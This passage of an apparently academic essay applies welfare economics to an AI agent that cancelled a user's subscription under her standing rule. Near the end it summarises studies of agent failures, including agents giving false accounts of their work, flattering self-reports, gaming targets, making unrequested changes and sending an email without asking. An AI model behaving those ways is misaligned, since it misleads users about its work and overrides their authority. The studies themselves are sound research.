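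Whether her choices conflict depends on whether notice counts as part of the option. If it does, she may have wanted to cancel with notice in January and objected in April to cancelling without it, which is consistent. If notice is separate from the option, there was only one way to cancel, and she chose it in January and rejected it in April. Her February choice doesn't settle the question, because p meant "pause it and notify her", and she may have picked it for the notification. The agent could distinguish the two interpretations by offering "cancel, and tell me a week before" for the next unused subscription.

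Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may disagree about what counts as ancillary. Their method works wherever analysts draw the line, and an agent and an auditor who disagree can at least use it to see what they disagree about. But calling something ancillary also leaves it out of the person's welfare. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disagrees with both theories, arguing that frames matter for welfare even though the person cannot control them when she chooses.

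Experimental evidence suggests that who makes the choice also matters. Bernheim and colleagues had participants divide money between themselves and a partner, such as by choosing between 2 dollars with 50 cents for the partner and 4 dollars with nothing for the partner. In other rounds, a computer picked the division. After each division, participants rated their guilt, pride and five other reactions, and the researchers used the participants' own choices to estimate how much each reaction mattered to them. By this measure, people were better off with a given division when the computer had picked it without showing them the alternative than when they had picked it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions.

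The experiment is weak evidence that people would be better off if an agent went ahead with a language course without asking, because no partner loses out in that case. Someone may be glad to escape responsibility for a selfish choice and still resent losing control over her own finances. In the same researchers' surveys, people expected to feel better about measures meant to improve their behavior, such as regular reminders to face important decisions, if taking part was voluntary.

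The agent also can't settle the matter by asking her whether she wants it to ask, because the question itself gives her a say, much as it made the man with the cash prize responsible for an unfair split. Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that, for the preferences they consider, adding choices between menus, and then between collections of menus, never reveals how she would rank outcomes that somebody else imposed on her. They propose asking people how each outcome would make them feel, and using their choices to work out how much those feelings matter. An agent could try this, but it would have to ask her many questions to make a decision about a 12-dollar subscription.

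### The subscription case

For now, we treat whether she was asked as an ancillary condition, and we treat February's options as though they concerned the language course. We also count the April complaint as a choice of k from {c, k}. In January she chose c, but it is unclear whether her options then included a pause. In February she chose p from {c, k, p}.

Under Bernheim and Rangel's definition, whether p was in the January set depends on the information available to her. If the agent's help page listed pausing, p was in the set even if she never read the page, though her not knowing about it might be a reason to discount the January choice. If no information available to her showed that the agent could pause a subscription, the set was {c, k}. The table gives the result for both cases.

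| | No pause available in January | Pause available in January |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | p P* c | No ranking |
| p and k | p P* k | p P* k |
| c and k | No ranking | No ranking |
| Weak optima in {c, k, p} | p | c and p |
| Weak optima in {c, k} | c and k | c and k |

If she could not have paused in January, only February's menu includes p. She chose p that month, so it is unambiguously chosen over both c and k. If she could have paused in January, she chose c over p that month, so P* does not rank p against c. It still ranks p above k, because she never chose k when p was available. P* does not rank c against k in either case, because she chose c over k in January and k over c in April.

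Option k drops out whenever a pause is available, which is odd because she asked for k in April. On this account, she asked for it when the only alternative was cancelling, but that reading of her complaint is debatable. The agent could have paused the course in April, and she could have said that she wished it had. If April's menu was really {c, k, p}, then she chose k over p, and P* does not rank those two either. The optima are then p and k if she could not have paused in January, and all three options if she could. So the case for pausing depends on which options she had in January and April, and nobody recorded them.

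When p ranks first, it is the best option by the standard of her own choices. That gives the agent a good reason to offer her a pause the next time a subscription goes unused, but it doesn't show that the agent had permission to pause under the January sentence, which says "cancel".

### How much a short record can support

Three options make four menus with more than one option, and the user's record covers only {c, k} and {c, k, p}, not {c, p} or {k, p}. Ten options would make 1,013 such menus. An agent will never have a record that meets the first of Bernheim and Rangel's assumptions, so their proof that P* has no cycles does not apply to a ranking the agent derives directly from its log.

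An agent that applied the definition literally would also make the more basic mistake of ranking options it had never seen her choose between. Suppose it has never offered to move her to a free version of the course. Then no record shows her choosing between cancelling and the free version, so each would count as unambiguously chosen over the other. At a minimum, the agent should not rank two options until it has seen her choose when both were available.

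The gaps in the record leave some conclusions less secure than others. *x* P* *y* is a claim about every counted situation, so counting another situation can defeat it but can't establish it if it had failed. If January and April both count as choices between c and k, no further choice will make P* rank those two. The ranking of p above c is much less secure, because P* would no longer rank p above c if she once picked c from {c, p}.

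Bernheim suggests filling in missing choices by extrapolating with a model of the person, running an experiment, or predicting the choice from other data, such as how satisfied she says she would be. Experiments are often expensive for economists, but an agent can run a small one by offering to cancel or pause a subscription whenever it reaches 60 days.

The agent would have to be careful how it presented the options, because it writes the message and therefore controls the frame. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who reads down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. If the user chooses this way and the agent always lists the pause first, she will pick p every time, and the record will show p unambiguously chosen over c. If the agent always listed cancelling first, the record might show the opposite. The theory avoids this problem because *C* covers every way of presenting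 the options that the observer thinks relevant, whereas a log contains only the ways the agent happened to use. It would help if the agent varied the order of the options.

February's choice has another weakness. Under the delegation test, a subscription's identity is part of the option, so pausing the February subscription and pausing the language course are different options. Strictly, the record contains no choice about pausing the course. The theory doesn't fill that gap, so the agent has to predict that she would treat the course like the other subscription. That may be a reasonable guess if both were cheap and forgotten, but it is a worse one if she meant to go back to the course, or if only the course had an old price she could lose.

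The April complaint is not strictly a choice either, since the account had already closed. But Bernheim and Rangel let an observer use any sort of evidence to work out *C*, so the complaint can still be evidence that she would have chosen k if the agent had offered her {c, k} in April. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably what she says now indicates what she would have chosen then.

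Suppose the agent asks about 50 unused subscriptions that the user regards as interchangeable, and she cancels 49 but keeps one because her finger slipped. P* then does not rank cancelling against keeping, just as it would not if she had kept 25. Because adding situations can only remove rankings, an agent that counts every choice will be able to infer less about her the longer it works for her. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if every conceivable situation counted, choice might be nearly useless as a guide. They propose counting fewer situations, which here requires a good reason to exclude the slip.

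An incomplete ranking can still be informative. Bernheim describes a study he did with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov on default contribution rates in American workplace pension plans. Workers behave as if opting out of the default were extremely burdensome, but most explanations imply that the apparent burden would be very small if they made the decision under other conditions. The best default depended surprisingly little on which choices the analyst counted, because only people who opt out bear the burden, and for them it is low anyway. When choices conflict, it is worth checking whether the conflict affects the decision at hand.

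*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines a similar standard for a person whose goals can change over time. It calls a system's way of acting "unambiguously desirable" if it ranks above inaction under all her reward functions. P* resembles this standard when any menu can occur under any ancillary condition and she chooses by a consistent ranking under each condition. Bernheim and Rangel prove that *x* P* *y* then holds exactly when she ranks *x* above *y* under every condition, as if she were several selves who all agreed.

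The two standards treat the subscription case differently because inaction here means keeping the course. Cancelling is not unambiguously desirable, since in April she preferred to keep the course. A pause qualifies only if she would have preferred it to keeping the course in both January and April. If there is any doubt, the agent leaves the course running. That protects her from a harmful action, but she gave the instruction because doing nothing was costing her money. P* does not favor inaction in this way, and in the table k drops out when a pause is available.

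An agent may also have trouble leaving c and k unranked if the people who supplied its training data were never allowed to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people providing data to align AI systems generally have to say which of two options they prefer, and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. It concludes that current alignment methods are flawed from the start. That seems too strong, since a model could still learn from forced answers that people are divided. But it could easily mistake division for indifference, and the two call for different behavior. If the user were indifferent between cancelling and keeping the course, a one-dollar discount would make keeping it better. But her choices in January and April conflict, and a one-dollar discount probably wouldn't have changed either.

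## Deciding which choices to set aside

If an observer stops counting the one slip among the user's 50 choices, P* again ranks cancelling above keeping. Bernheim and Rangel point out that, in general, counting fewer situations can add rankings but can't remove them, provided the user still faces both options in some of those still counted.

An observer who is free to exclude choices can get almost any ranking. The January and April choices conflict over whether to cancel the course (c) or keep it (k). An agent that ignores the April choice will conclude that cancelling is better for her, and one that ignores the January choice will conclude the opposite. An agent's maker that earned a commission on renewals would have an interest in ignoring the January choice. An observer therefore needs a reason to exclude a choice, and that reason must not depend on the resulting ranking.

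### Choices made under a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for setting aside a choice is that the person was wrong about her options. She may have noticed only a few of them, forgotten a relevant fact, or predicted the consequences badly. Bernheim and Rangel call such choices suspect and propose to identify them with evidence other than choices.

Suppose a man chooses *x* over *y* when he hears both described, but *y* over *x* when part of the description is in writing. His choices alone don't show which one to trust. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust his choice of *x*, because he couldn't read the written part. This evidence is about the lighting, so an observer can use it without a view on whether *x* is better than *y*.

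Their best-known example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, although she knows that traffic comes from the right. Her step into the road isn't evidence that she wants to be hit, so an observer trying to learn what she wants should look at the choices she makes when she is paying attention to the traffic.

They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts her choices in non-suspect situations. On this definition, she misunderstands her options but chooses correctly given that understanding.

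Bernheim restated the idea in 2016. He asks whether a person's view of the options fits the information available to her, and calls a mismatch "characterization failure". He avoids defining a mistake as a choice that goes against her true preferences, because that is circular if we also infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. A mismatch alone does not make a choice a mistake. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas and picks it. Her choice was a mistake if she would pick the red box after looking inside both, but it was fine if she likes pears better than apples anyway.

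Bernheim also rejects regret as a test, because using it favors the later point of view over the earlier one without a reason. So the user's complaint in April does not by itself show that her choice in January was a mistake. It could help show this if it revealed something she had misunderstood in January, such as the price of rejoining.

This is a narrow definition. Someone who knows exactly what she is buying at two in the morning has not made a mistake in this sense, even if she regrets it the next day. Bernheim and Rangel justify discounting the choices of people with addictions by citing evidence from neuroscience that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. Most observers will have weaker evidence. When reasonable people would agree that a situation invites misunderstanding, but hard evidence is lacking, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating the choice as provisionally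 suspect and checking whether the conclusion changes if the choice is counted. An auditor could easily report both results.

### What the user knew in January

Not knowing her options makes the user's January choice to "cancel" suspect only if she could have found out about pausing a subscription and hadn't. If the agent had no pause function then, she was right about her options. If it had one and she knew about it, her choice of c over p still counts.

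An agent's log may contain several kinds of evidence about this:

- The date on which the pause function became available.
- Any message or settings screen that offered a pause before she wrote the instruction. This shows that she could have known, but not that she read it.
- Any earlier occasion when she paused something or asked to. This is strong evidence that she knew.
- Her reply in February. If she wrote "I didn't know you could do that", she was probably telling the truth, because there was no dispute yet.

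The auditor could also ask her what she thought the agent could do with an unused subscription. This is a good question because it is about her beliefs, not what she would have liked. Her memory may be unreliable by then, especially after an argument with the agent. The agent would have done better to list the options in January and record her answer.

Suppose the evidence shows that she didn't know she could pause. If the agent ignores January entirely, February and April, read as before, give a complete ranking of p, then k, then c. That makes cancelling the worst option, which seems too strong a conclusion. Her ignorance of pausing is a good reason to doubt that she preferred cancelling to pausing, but not that she preferred cancelling to keeping.

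Bernheim and Rangel mention a better approach. An observer who knows which options the person thought she had can treat her choice as a choice from those options. They suspect that economists can rarely do this, but it is easy here. The January choice becomes a choice of c from {c, k}. The ranking is then the same as if the agent had been unable to pause, with p first and c and k still unranked against each other.

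A mistaken belief about the price of rejoining would matter more, because it concerns cancelling itself. If she thought she could always rejoin at 12 dollars a month, her choice in January is no evidence that she preferred cancelling on the real terms to keeping the course.

She also quite likely didn't think of the course at all. Bernheim and Rangel count failures of memory among the reasons to suspect a choice, and her list of subscriptions was available to her. But if forgetting one case makes an instruction suspect, almost every standing instruction is suspect, because people write them to avoid going through the cases. The solution is to treat her choice in January as a choice of a rule, which she probably understood, and not as a choice about the course.

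An observer could set aside her January choice as evidence of what is better for her and still find that she had authorized the agent to cancel the course, because discounting the choice in this way doesn't revoke the instruction.

### Patterns, majorities and choices between choices

Sometimes one choice looks out of place even though nothing suggests a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel consider counting the choices that form a coherent pattern and ignoring isolated exceptions. This seems sensible for the user who cancelled 49 subscriptions and kept one. But any choice is coherent by itself, so an observer has to decide how large a pattern must be to count.

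When the record is short, coherence may not show which choice to set aside. In the subscription case, February's choice fits with January's, if she had no pause available then, and equally well with April's, so coherence gives no reason to drop April's choice rather than January's.

An observer could also go with whatever the user chooses most often. Bernheim and Rangel object that there are several ways to count choices. If an agent asks the same question in ten slightly different wordings, it is unclear whether her answers are ten choices or one. They also object that she may choose best under rare conditions. Perhaps she approved 49 cancellations from her phone without reading the details, but kept the fiftieth subscription after checking what it offered. Her decision to keep it would then be the most informative choice in the record.

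For the user whose finger slipped, the slip itself is a better reason to exclude the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest in a footnote that evidence of an impairment that stops people from carrying out their intentions could also be relevant, and a slip is a minor impairment of this kind. The evidence might be log entries recording that she pressed "keep" and tried to change it two seconds later.

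Bernheim and Rangel argue that we can't settle which of her choices should count by asking her to decide. They call such a decision a meta-choice, meaning a choice between choices. Suppose a man would choose *x* over *y* on the day he receives it, but *y* over *x* the day before. If we ask him which of these choices to respect, he has to answer before the day itself, since afterwards it is too late. His answer is therefore another choice made in advance, like his choice of *y*, so it can't show whether choices made in advance are a better guide than choices made in the moment.

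This problem applies to meta-choices in general. A meta-choice is one more choice, and adding a choice to those already counted can never give P* a new ranking. It helps only if the observer also excludes the choice it rejected, which gives the meta-choice a higher status than the original. To justify that by choice alone, the observer would have to ask the person to choose between the meta-choice and the original, then ask again about that answer, and so on without end. Her answers might not agree from one level to the next. For the same reason, Ferreira's proposal to ask Norah which of her snack choices she would want to repeat needs some justification other than choice.

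Asking the user can still be useful despite this argument. If she says, "When my messages conflict, follow the latest one," her answer has the authority of an instruction. It also deserves more weight if she understood her options better when she answered than when she first chose.

### When a rule and a choice conflict

The statistician Leonard Savage once chose between gambles in a way that broke an axiom of his own theory. After rewriting the gambles as draws from the same 100 lottery tickets, he reversed one of his choices and said he had corrected an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same.

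The main experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first of its three parts, subjects saw general rules for choosing between lotteries and decided whether to have each one determine their choices or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms. One of them, transitivity, requires a person who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Six others were deliberately bad rules that reversed the standard ones. The reverse of transitivity, for example, would require that same person to choose C over A. The bad rules tested whether subjects were simply agreeing to any rule the experimenters offered.

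In the second part, subjects made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the axioms in such choices. In the third, subjects saw each rule they had accepted next to their choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. All their decisions could affect their pay, and they made the revisions before learning any lottery's outcome.

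Subjects accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time. But accepting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. Subjects who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The table shows what subjects did when their choices broke a rule they had accepted. It includes a shorter online study of 500 people, which focused on the independence axiom. This axiom requires that if someone chooses lottery A over lottery B, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions does not change her choice.

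| Rule that the choices broke | Violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Six reversed rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, subjects changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

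In the laboratory, subjects were more than three times as likely to give up their choices as a standard rule. With the reversed rules, they more often gave up the rule, so a general willingness to follow rules does not explain the result. The online result is much less convincing, because people treated a sensible rule and its opposite almost identically. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to less attentive subjects and to the difficulty of the independence axiom. The laboratory results also varied by rule. Subjects changed their choices in 79% of violations of the rule that they should choose consistently between the same two lotteries, but in only 34% of violations of independence.

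Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as a better guide to what people want. This looks like a meta-choice, but they justify it on the grounds that subjects had more information when they revised, since they could see the rule, their choices and the conflict together. That is a good reason if subjects broke the rule because they hadn't noticed it applied, but a weaker one if they revised because they like to look consistent. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right.

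The experiment does support the conclusion that an agent should not assume a user has abandoned her standing instruction when she makes a choice that conflicts with it. The agent could show her the instruction and the choice side by side and let her change either, without suggesting which. It should also expect some conflicts to remain, since subjects left more than a third of theirs unresolved.

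The experiment does not show that a user who objects to one result of her rule has probably made a mistake. Its rules were principles of consistency, which leave little room for exceptions, and subjects had no way to write any. "Cancel any subscription I have not used for 60 days" is a practical policy, to which a person can sensibly want an exception for a language course. If the user says that she would write the January sentence again but would not cancel the course, the experiment would count her as inconsistent, but adding "except the language course" would resolve the conflict. Hindsight may also affect her answer because she has seen how the cancellation turned out, whereas it could not affect the subjects' answers.

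### Learning from people whom the default does not affect

If most of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose choices are not. A company that runs agents for many users has plenty of other people's choices to learn from, but it must still work out which to trust. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, propose relying on people who would choose the same thing however the question was framed. Their method works even if each person answers only once.

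In an invented example, a company asks its users what to do with files they have not opened for a year. For a random half, the agent keeps the files unless the user says otherwise, and 30% choose deletion. For the other half, it deletes the files unless the user says otherwise, and 80% end up with deletion.

If the default only ever pushes people toward itself, the 30% of users who choose deletion when keeping is the default would also choose it when deletion is the default, so they always want deletion. Similarly, the 20% who keep their files when deletion is the default would keep them either way. The other 50% would go along with whichever default they get.

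| Type of user | Choice if keeping is the default | Choice if deletion is the default | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | Delete | Delete | 30% |
| Always keeps | Keep | Keep | 20% |
| Follows the default | Keep | Delete | 50% |

Half of the users therefore choose consistently, and 60% of those (30 of every 50) want deletion. In general, if a share *a* choose deletion when keeping is the default and a share *b* choose it when deletion is the default, the share of consistent users who want deletion is *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*).

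We can't use the other half's choices to infer what they want. The share of all users who want deletion is therefore between 30%, if none of that half want it, and 80%, if all of them do.

These results depend on four assumptions:

- The default does not change what people want to happen to their files.
- The users who get one default are like the users who get the other. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance.
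- People who would choose the same thing under both defaults want what they choose.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

The last assumption fails if some users dislike the agent's suggestions and do the opposite. At least 60% of the consistent users then want deletion, but the range for the whole population widens to between 10% and 100%. The third assumption fails if users share a misunderstanding unrelated to the default. If many think they can recover deleted files for a year when they have only 30 days, they may choose deletion under both defaults, and an analyst would take their mistake for a preference.

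People who follow the default may differ from the rest, so the share of them who want deletion may not be 60%. People with strong views have more reason to override a default, and people with more experience may find it easier. Goldin and Reck found signs of such a difference in an American company's pension plan. When employees had to opt in, 49% enrolled, and when they had to opt out, 86% stayed enrolled. By the same calculation, 63% of employees chose consistently, and 78% of those wanted to enroll. But demographic groups in which more employees chose consistently also tended to have more employees who wanted to enroll. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the employees who followed the default wanted to enroll. A different model, in which people override the default only when enough is at stake for them, gave 56%.

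The company could learn more by making the decision easier for a random group of users, for example with a clearer message. Suppose 35% of this group choose deletion when keeping is the default and 65% when deletion is. Now 70% choose consistently, up from 50%. The share who always choose deletion has risen by only five percentage points, so only a quarter of the additional 20% want deletion. The users who needed a clearer message therefore mostly want to keep their files, unlike those who were consistent all along. This works if the clearer message makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change what anyone wants.

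Even a precise figure for the population may mislead an agent about one user. Under the four assumptions, a user who kept her files when deletion was the default wants to keep them, whatever most people want. If she instead accepted deletion as the default, the chance that she would also have chosen it with keeping as the default is only 30/80, or 37.5%.

The subscription case is harder still because the user went against the default both times. An analyst would classify her as someone who always cancels based on January alone, or as someone who always keeps based on April alone. If only the default had changed, she would be the sort of person the fourth assumption rules out. But by April she also knew which subscription she was losing and what it would cost to rejoin, and either may have changed her mind.

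### The rational agent inside the person

All these methods remove the effects of something, such as a misunderstanding or a default, and treat what remains as a guide. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be no set of consistent preferences underneath. They argue that many behavioral economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts what the agent wants before the person acts on it. "Purifying" a person's preferences then means working out what the inner agent would have chosen. But these economists don't explain how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning would produce consistent preferences.

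They illustrate this with Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Someone with Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control might still be influenced by the position of the cake. He would know everything about how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he can take whichever is at the front without making any error of reasoning, so removing all of Joe's errors would not reveal whether he prefers cake or fruit.

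Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, it is reasonable to say that a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. A false belief about the cost of rejoining the language course is similar, since anyone can check the price. Whether learning a language is worth 12 dollars a month to someone who hasn't logged in for 63 days is more like the choice between cake and fruit, where there is no objective ranking.

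Their objection is strongest against methods that correct a person's choices to fit a theory. They describe a proposal for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor would estimate how far the patient departs from the standard theory of choice under risk, remove those departures, and act on the corrected preferences. An AI agent could easily do the same with a user's history and end up with a consistent ranking that the user may never have held.

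They consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach similar to these, but much of the criticism doesn't apply to it. Bernheim and Rangel exclude choices that rest on a misunderstanding and accept any conflicts among the remaining choices. If Joe took the cake because he didn't see the fruit, they would set that choice aside. If he saw both and still took whichever was in front, they would leave cake and fruit unranked, as the objection seems to imply they should.

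Bernheim shares the doubt about hidden preferences. He points out that a framework that has to identify a person's "true" preferences has nothing to identify if she decides by a procedure and has no underlying goals. Someone who works through a checklist, for example, can satisfy the weak axiom and look as though she were maximizing something. In 2016 he added that if an economist claims a man secretly prefers salad, but no setting would ever lead him to choose it, we should doubt that he has the preference.

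*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification, arguing that it needs no inner agent if rationality is structural (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural (how she reasons). This may answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't help the agent with the language course. The rankings p, c, k and p, k, c are equally coherent, so coherence alone cannot show which is the user's.

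Sugden's alternative is for economists to look for arrangements that each person could accept as being to their advantage, rather than ask what a benevolent planner would consider best for them. Economists would value people's opportunity to get what they want when they want it, whether or not their wants are consistent over time. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's book as an attempt to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the basis of normative economics.

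On this view, the agent can compare the opportunities each action leaves the user, without having to discover whether she really prefers cancelling or keeping a subscription. Cancelling a news site that she can rejoin at the same price takes away very little, while cancelling the course takes away the 12-dollar rate for good. But she also values being able to have the agent carry out her instructions. If it kept every subscription running in case she changed her mind, she would lose that opportunity and keep paying for things she had told it to cancel.

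## What a later reaction is evidence of

In the subscription case, the user's complaint in April can be read as a choice to keep the language course, as it has been in the rankings so far. But she may have been objecting to the price of rejoining, to the agent's failure to tell her, or to her own wording of the rule, and each of these would mean something different about what she wanted.

### Six causes of a complaint

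The table lists six possible causes of her complaint. For each cause, it gives other signs one would expect to find and a question that would help test for it.

| Cause | What else one would expect to observe | A question to ask her |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the instruction | Other people who read the January sentence would not have cancelled the course. She still likes the sentence as it stands. | "Does your sentence, as you wrote it, cover this course?" |
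| She drafted the instruction badly | She agrees that her words covered the course. She would object to similar cases too, such as other subscriptions with an old rate. | "What would you add to the sentence, and would you have added it in January?" |
| Her wishes changed | She accepted similar cancellations earlier, and something has happened in her life since. | "Would you have minded if the agent had cancelled the course in January?" |
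| She learned something new | She complained when she discovered a particular fact, not when she discovered the cancellation. | "Would you still object if you could rejoin at 12 dollars?" |
| The outcome was unlucky | She did not complain about similar cancellations that turned out well. | "Should the agent cancel this other unused subscription?" (before anyone knows how that will turn out) |
| She resents that nobody asked her | She accepts the result and does nothing to reverse it. She also objects to unannounced actions that turned out well. | "What would you have said if the agent had asked you first?" |

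The agent could have misread the word "used". If it counted logins, and she had been listening to downloaded lessons on the train, it cancelled a course she was using. Her complaint would then be no reason to doubt that she wanted to drop unused subscriptions. An auditor might be able to check from the download dates whether she was using the course, without asking her.

Learning something new is easy to confuse with a change of wishes. If she would have exempted the course in January had she known that rejoining costs 18 dollars, only her information has changed. If she would have cancelled it even at that price, but has since planned a trip abroad, then her wishes have changed. (A lasting change raises further problems, especially if the agent helped to cause it.)

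The agent could have looked up the 18-dollar price, so it was not really bad luck. It would have been bad luck if, when the agent cancelled, the course had let former members return at 12 dollars, and then had unexpectedly withdrawn the offer a week later. The agent's decision would have been equally good whether or not the offer lasted, but she would probably have complained only if it was withdrawn.

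An agent needs to tell these causes apart because they call for different changes. If the agent misread her, it should keep the rule and apply it properly. If she drafted the rule badly, the rule needs an exception. If she didn't know the price, the agent should mention prices in future. Bad luck may call for no change. If she only minded that nobody asked, the agent should ask next time, but it has no reason to think she wanted the course.

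A reaction can have several causes at once. If she says she would have agreed to the cancellation, she probably objects only to the way it happened. If she says she would have refused, she objects to the result and may also resent that nobody asked her.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) simulates the users of coding agents from recordings of real sessions, to predict how their reactions depend on what an agent does. The simulator keeps a list of what the user wanted, the standards by which she accepted or rejected the work, and the conditions under which she raised or dropped a request, such as learning something from the agent. The researchers replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. They scored each agent on a combination of success and how few messages the simulated user had to send. The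 agent that avoided the actions scored better in 66% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. With a simulator that relied on a script of the user's recorded messages, the figure was 56%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

An agent could in principle use such a simulator to estimate whether its user would have complained if it had asked first. The method isn't yet accurate enough to settle a dispute with one person. The simulated replies scored only 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and in about half of the replays the simulated user asked for work the real user never requested.

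### What people object to in practice

Most evidence on how people react to agents comes from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns, and it stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

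These figures depend on labels from language models. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the conversation up to each prompt and classified the prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback. Two of the researchers tested it by labelling 100 prompts by hand and settling their disagreements. The model agreed with them on whether the user was pushing back in 79% of cases, and on which of the four labels applied in 67%. Before settling their disagreements, the two researchers had agreed with each other in 94% and 89% of cases, respectively. Baumann and colleagues chose this model partly because it was cheap to run, and they warn against taking the labels at face value.

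Another model labelled the user a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. These figures probably leave out developers who changed their minds only once, because the model's instructions were to pick the user's dominant pattern over the whole session and not to give much weight to a single incident. The "correction" label covers both objections to a mistake ("you changed the wrong file") and changes of mind ("on second thought, skip the tests"), so we can't tell from the 46% how often the agent was wrong and how often the user wanted something new.

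Pushback was especially common in work on the visible parts of websites and apps, where it appeared in 74% of prompts. People find it hard to describe how a page should look before they have seen one, so some of these users may have discovered what they wanted as they went along.

At Meta, engineers can click "Like" or "Dislike" on a coding agent's work. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of disliked runs by hand and found three main problems: the agent departed from its instructions, got stuck in a loop, or kept failing to use its tools. They then used a language model to look for these problems in about 43,000 runs, whether or not anyone had disliked them. In 16% of these runs the agent did not follow instructions, and in 7% it made changes nobody had requested.

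All three categories describe faults of the agent. If an engineer disliked a run because she had worded her request badly, the researchers would most naturally have classified it as a failure to follow instructions, since their definition covers departures from her intent as well as from her words. Their figures therefore don't measure how often the user's wording was the problem.

Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started from what users call failures. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user had not expected. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task.

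| What the user complained about | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| The agent ran too long, cost too much or stopped too early | 29.0% |
| It departed from instructions, an agreed plan or the expected procedure | 26.8% |
| It gave a false account of its work, tools or surroundings | 17.3% |
| It misjudged how much authority it had | 15.7% |
| It was overconfident, flattering or too generous about its own work | 6.8% |
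| It exposed private information | 2.5% |
| It met a target while missing the point | 1.9% |

The complaints about authority included consequential actions that the agent took without asking (4.2% of all descriptions) and unnecessary requests for permission (1.2%). This difference is not good evidence that people would rather have an agent ask too often than too seldom. If agents generally ask as rarely as Claude Code did in SWE-chat, users have few chances to complain about being asked. People also tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to measure how common each one is.

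### Objecting to an action one requested

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) uses the term "delegation regret" for regret that an agent acted beyond what one would have authorized, even though it made no error. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks. One was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing the student a draft. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5.

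| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

When the researchers asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. Most of them considered the email adequate or good. One acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it, but thought there should be a safeguard before "final actions".

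The study supports the idea that people can accept what an agent did and still object to how it did it, but not as firmly as the unanimous answers suggest. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some students may have been unhappy with the work. A question about the riskiest part of a task invites an objection. All the students also did the tasks in the same order. The researchers decided that the agent should send the email, so the students had not really chosen to delegate that step.

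If a user objects after an agent sends an email, the objection is poor evidence that the agent exceeded its instructions, because the task was to send the email. It is better evidence of how the user would want an agent to handle the next one.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students wanted the agent to ask because the email reached another person and nobody could take it back. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified a file, which the student could inspect before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in other ways. If they are right, the user in the subscription case would be more likely to resent the agent for canceling the language course unannounced than for canceling a subscription she could rejoin at the same price.

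### How the outcome affects the reaction

By April the user knew what the agent had done and what it would take to reverse it. Such knowledge can change people's judgments without their noticing. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the best-known experiments on this effect.

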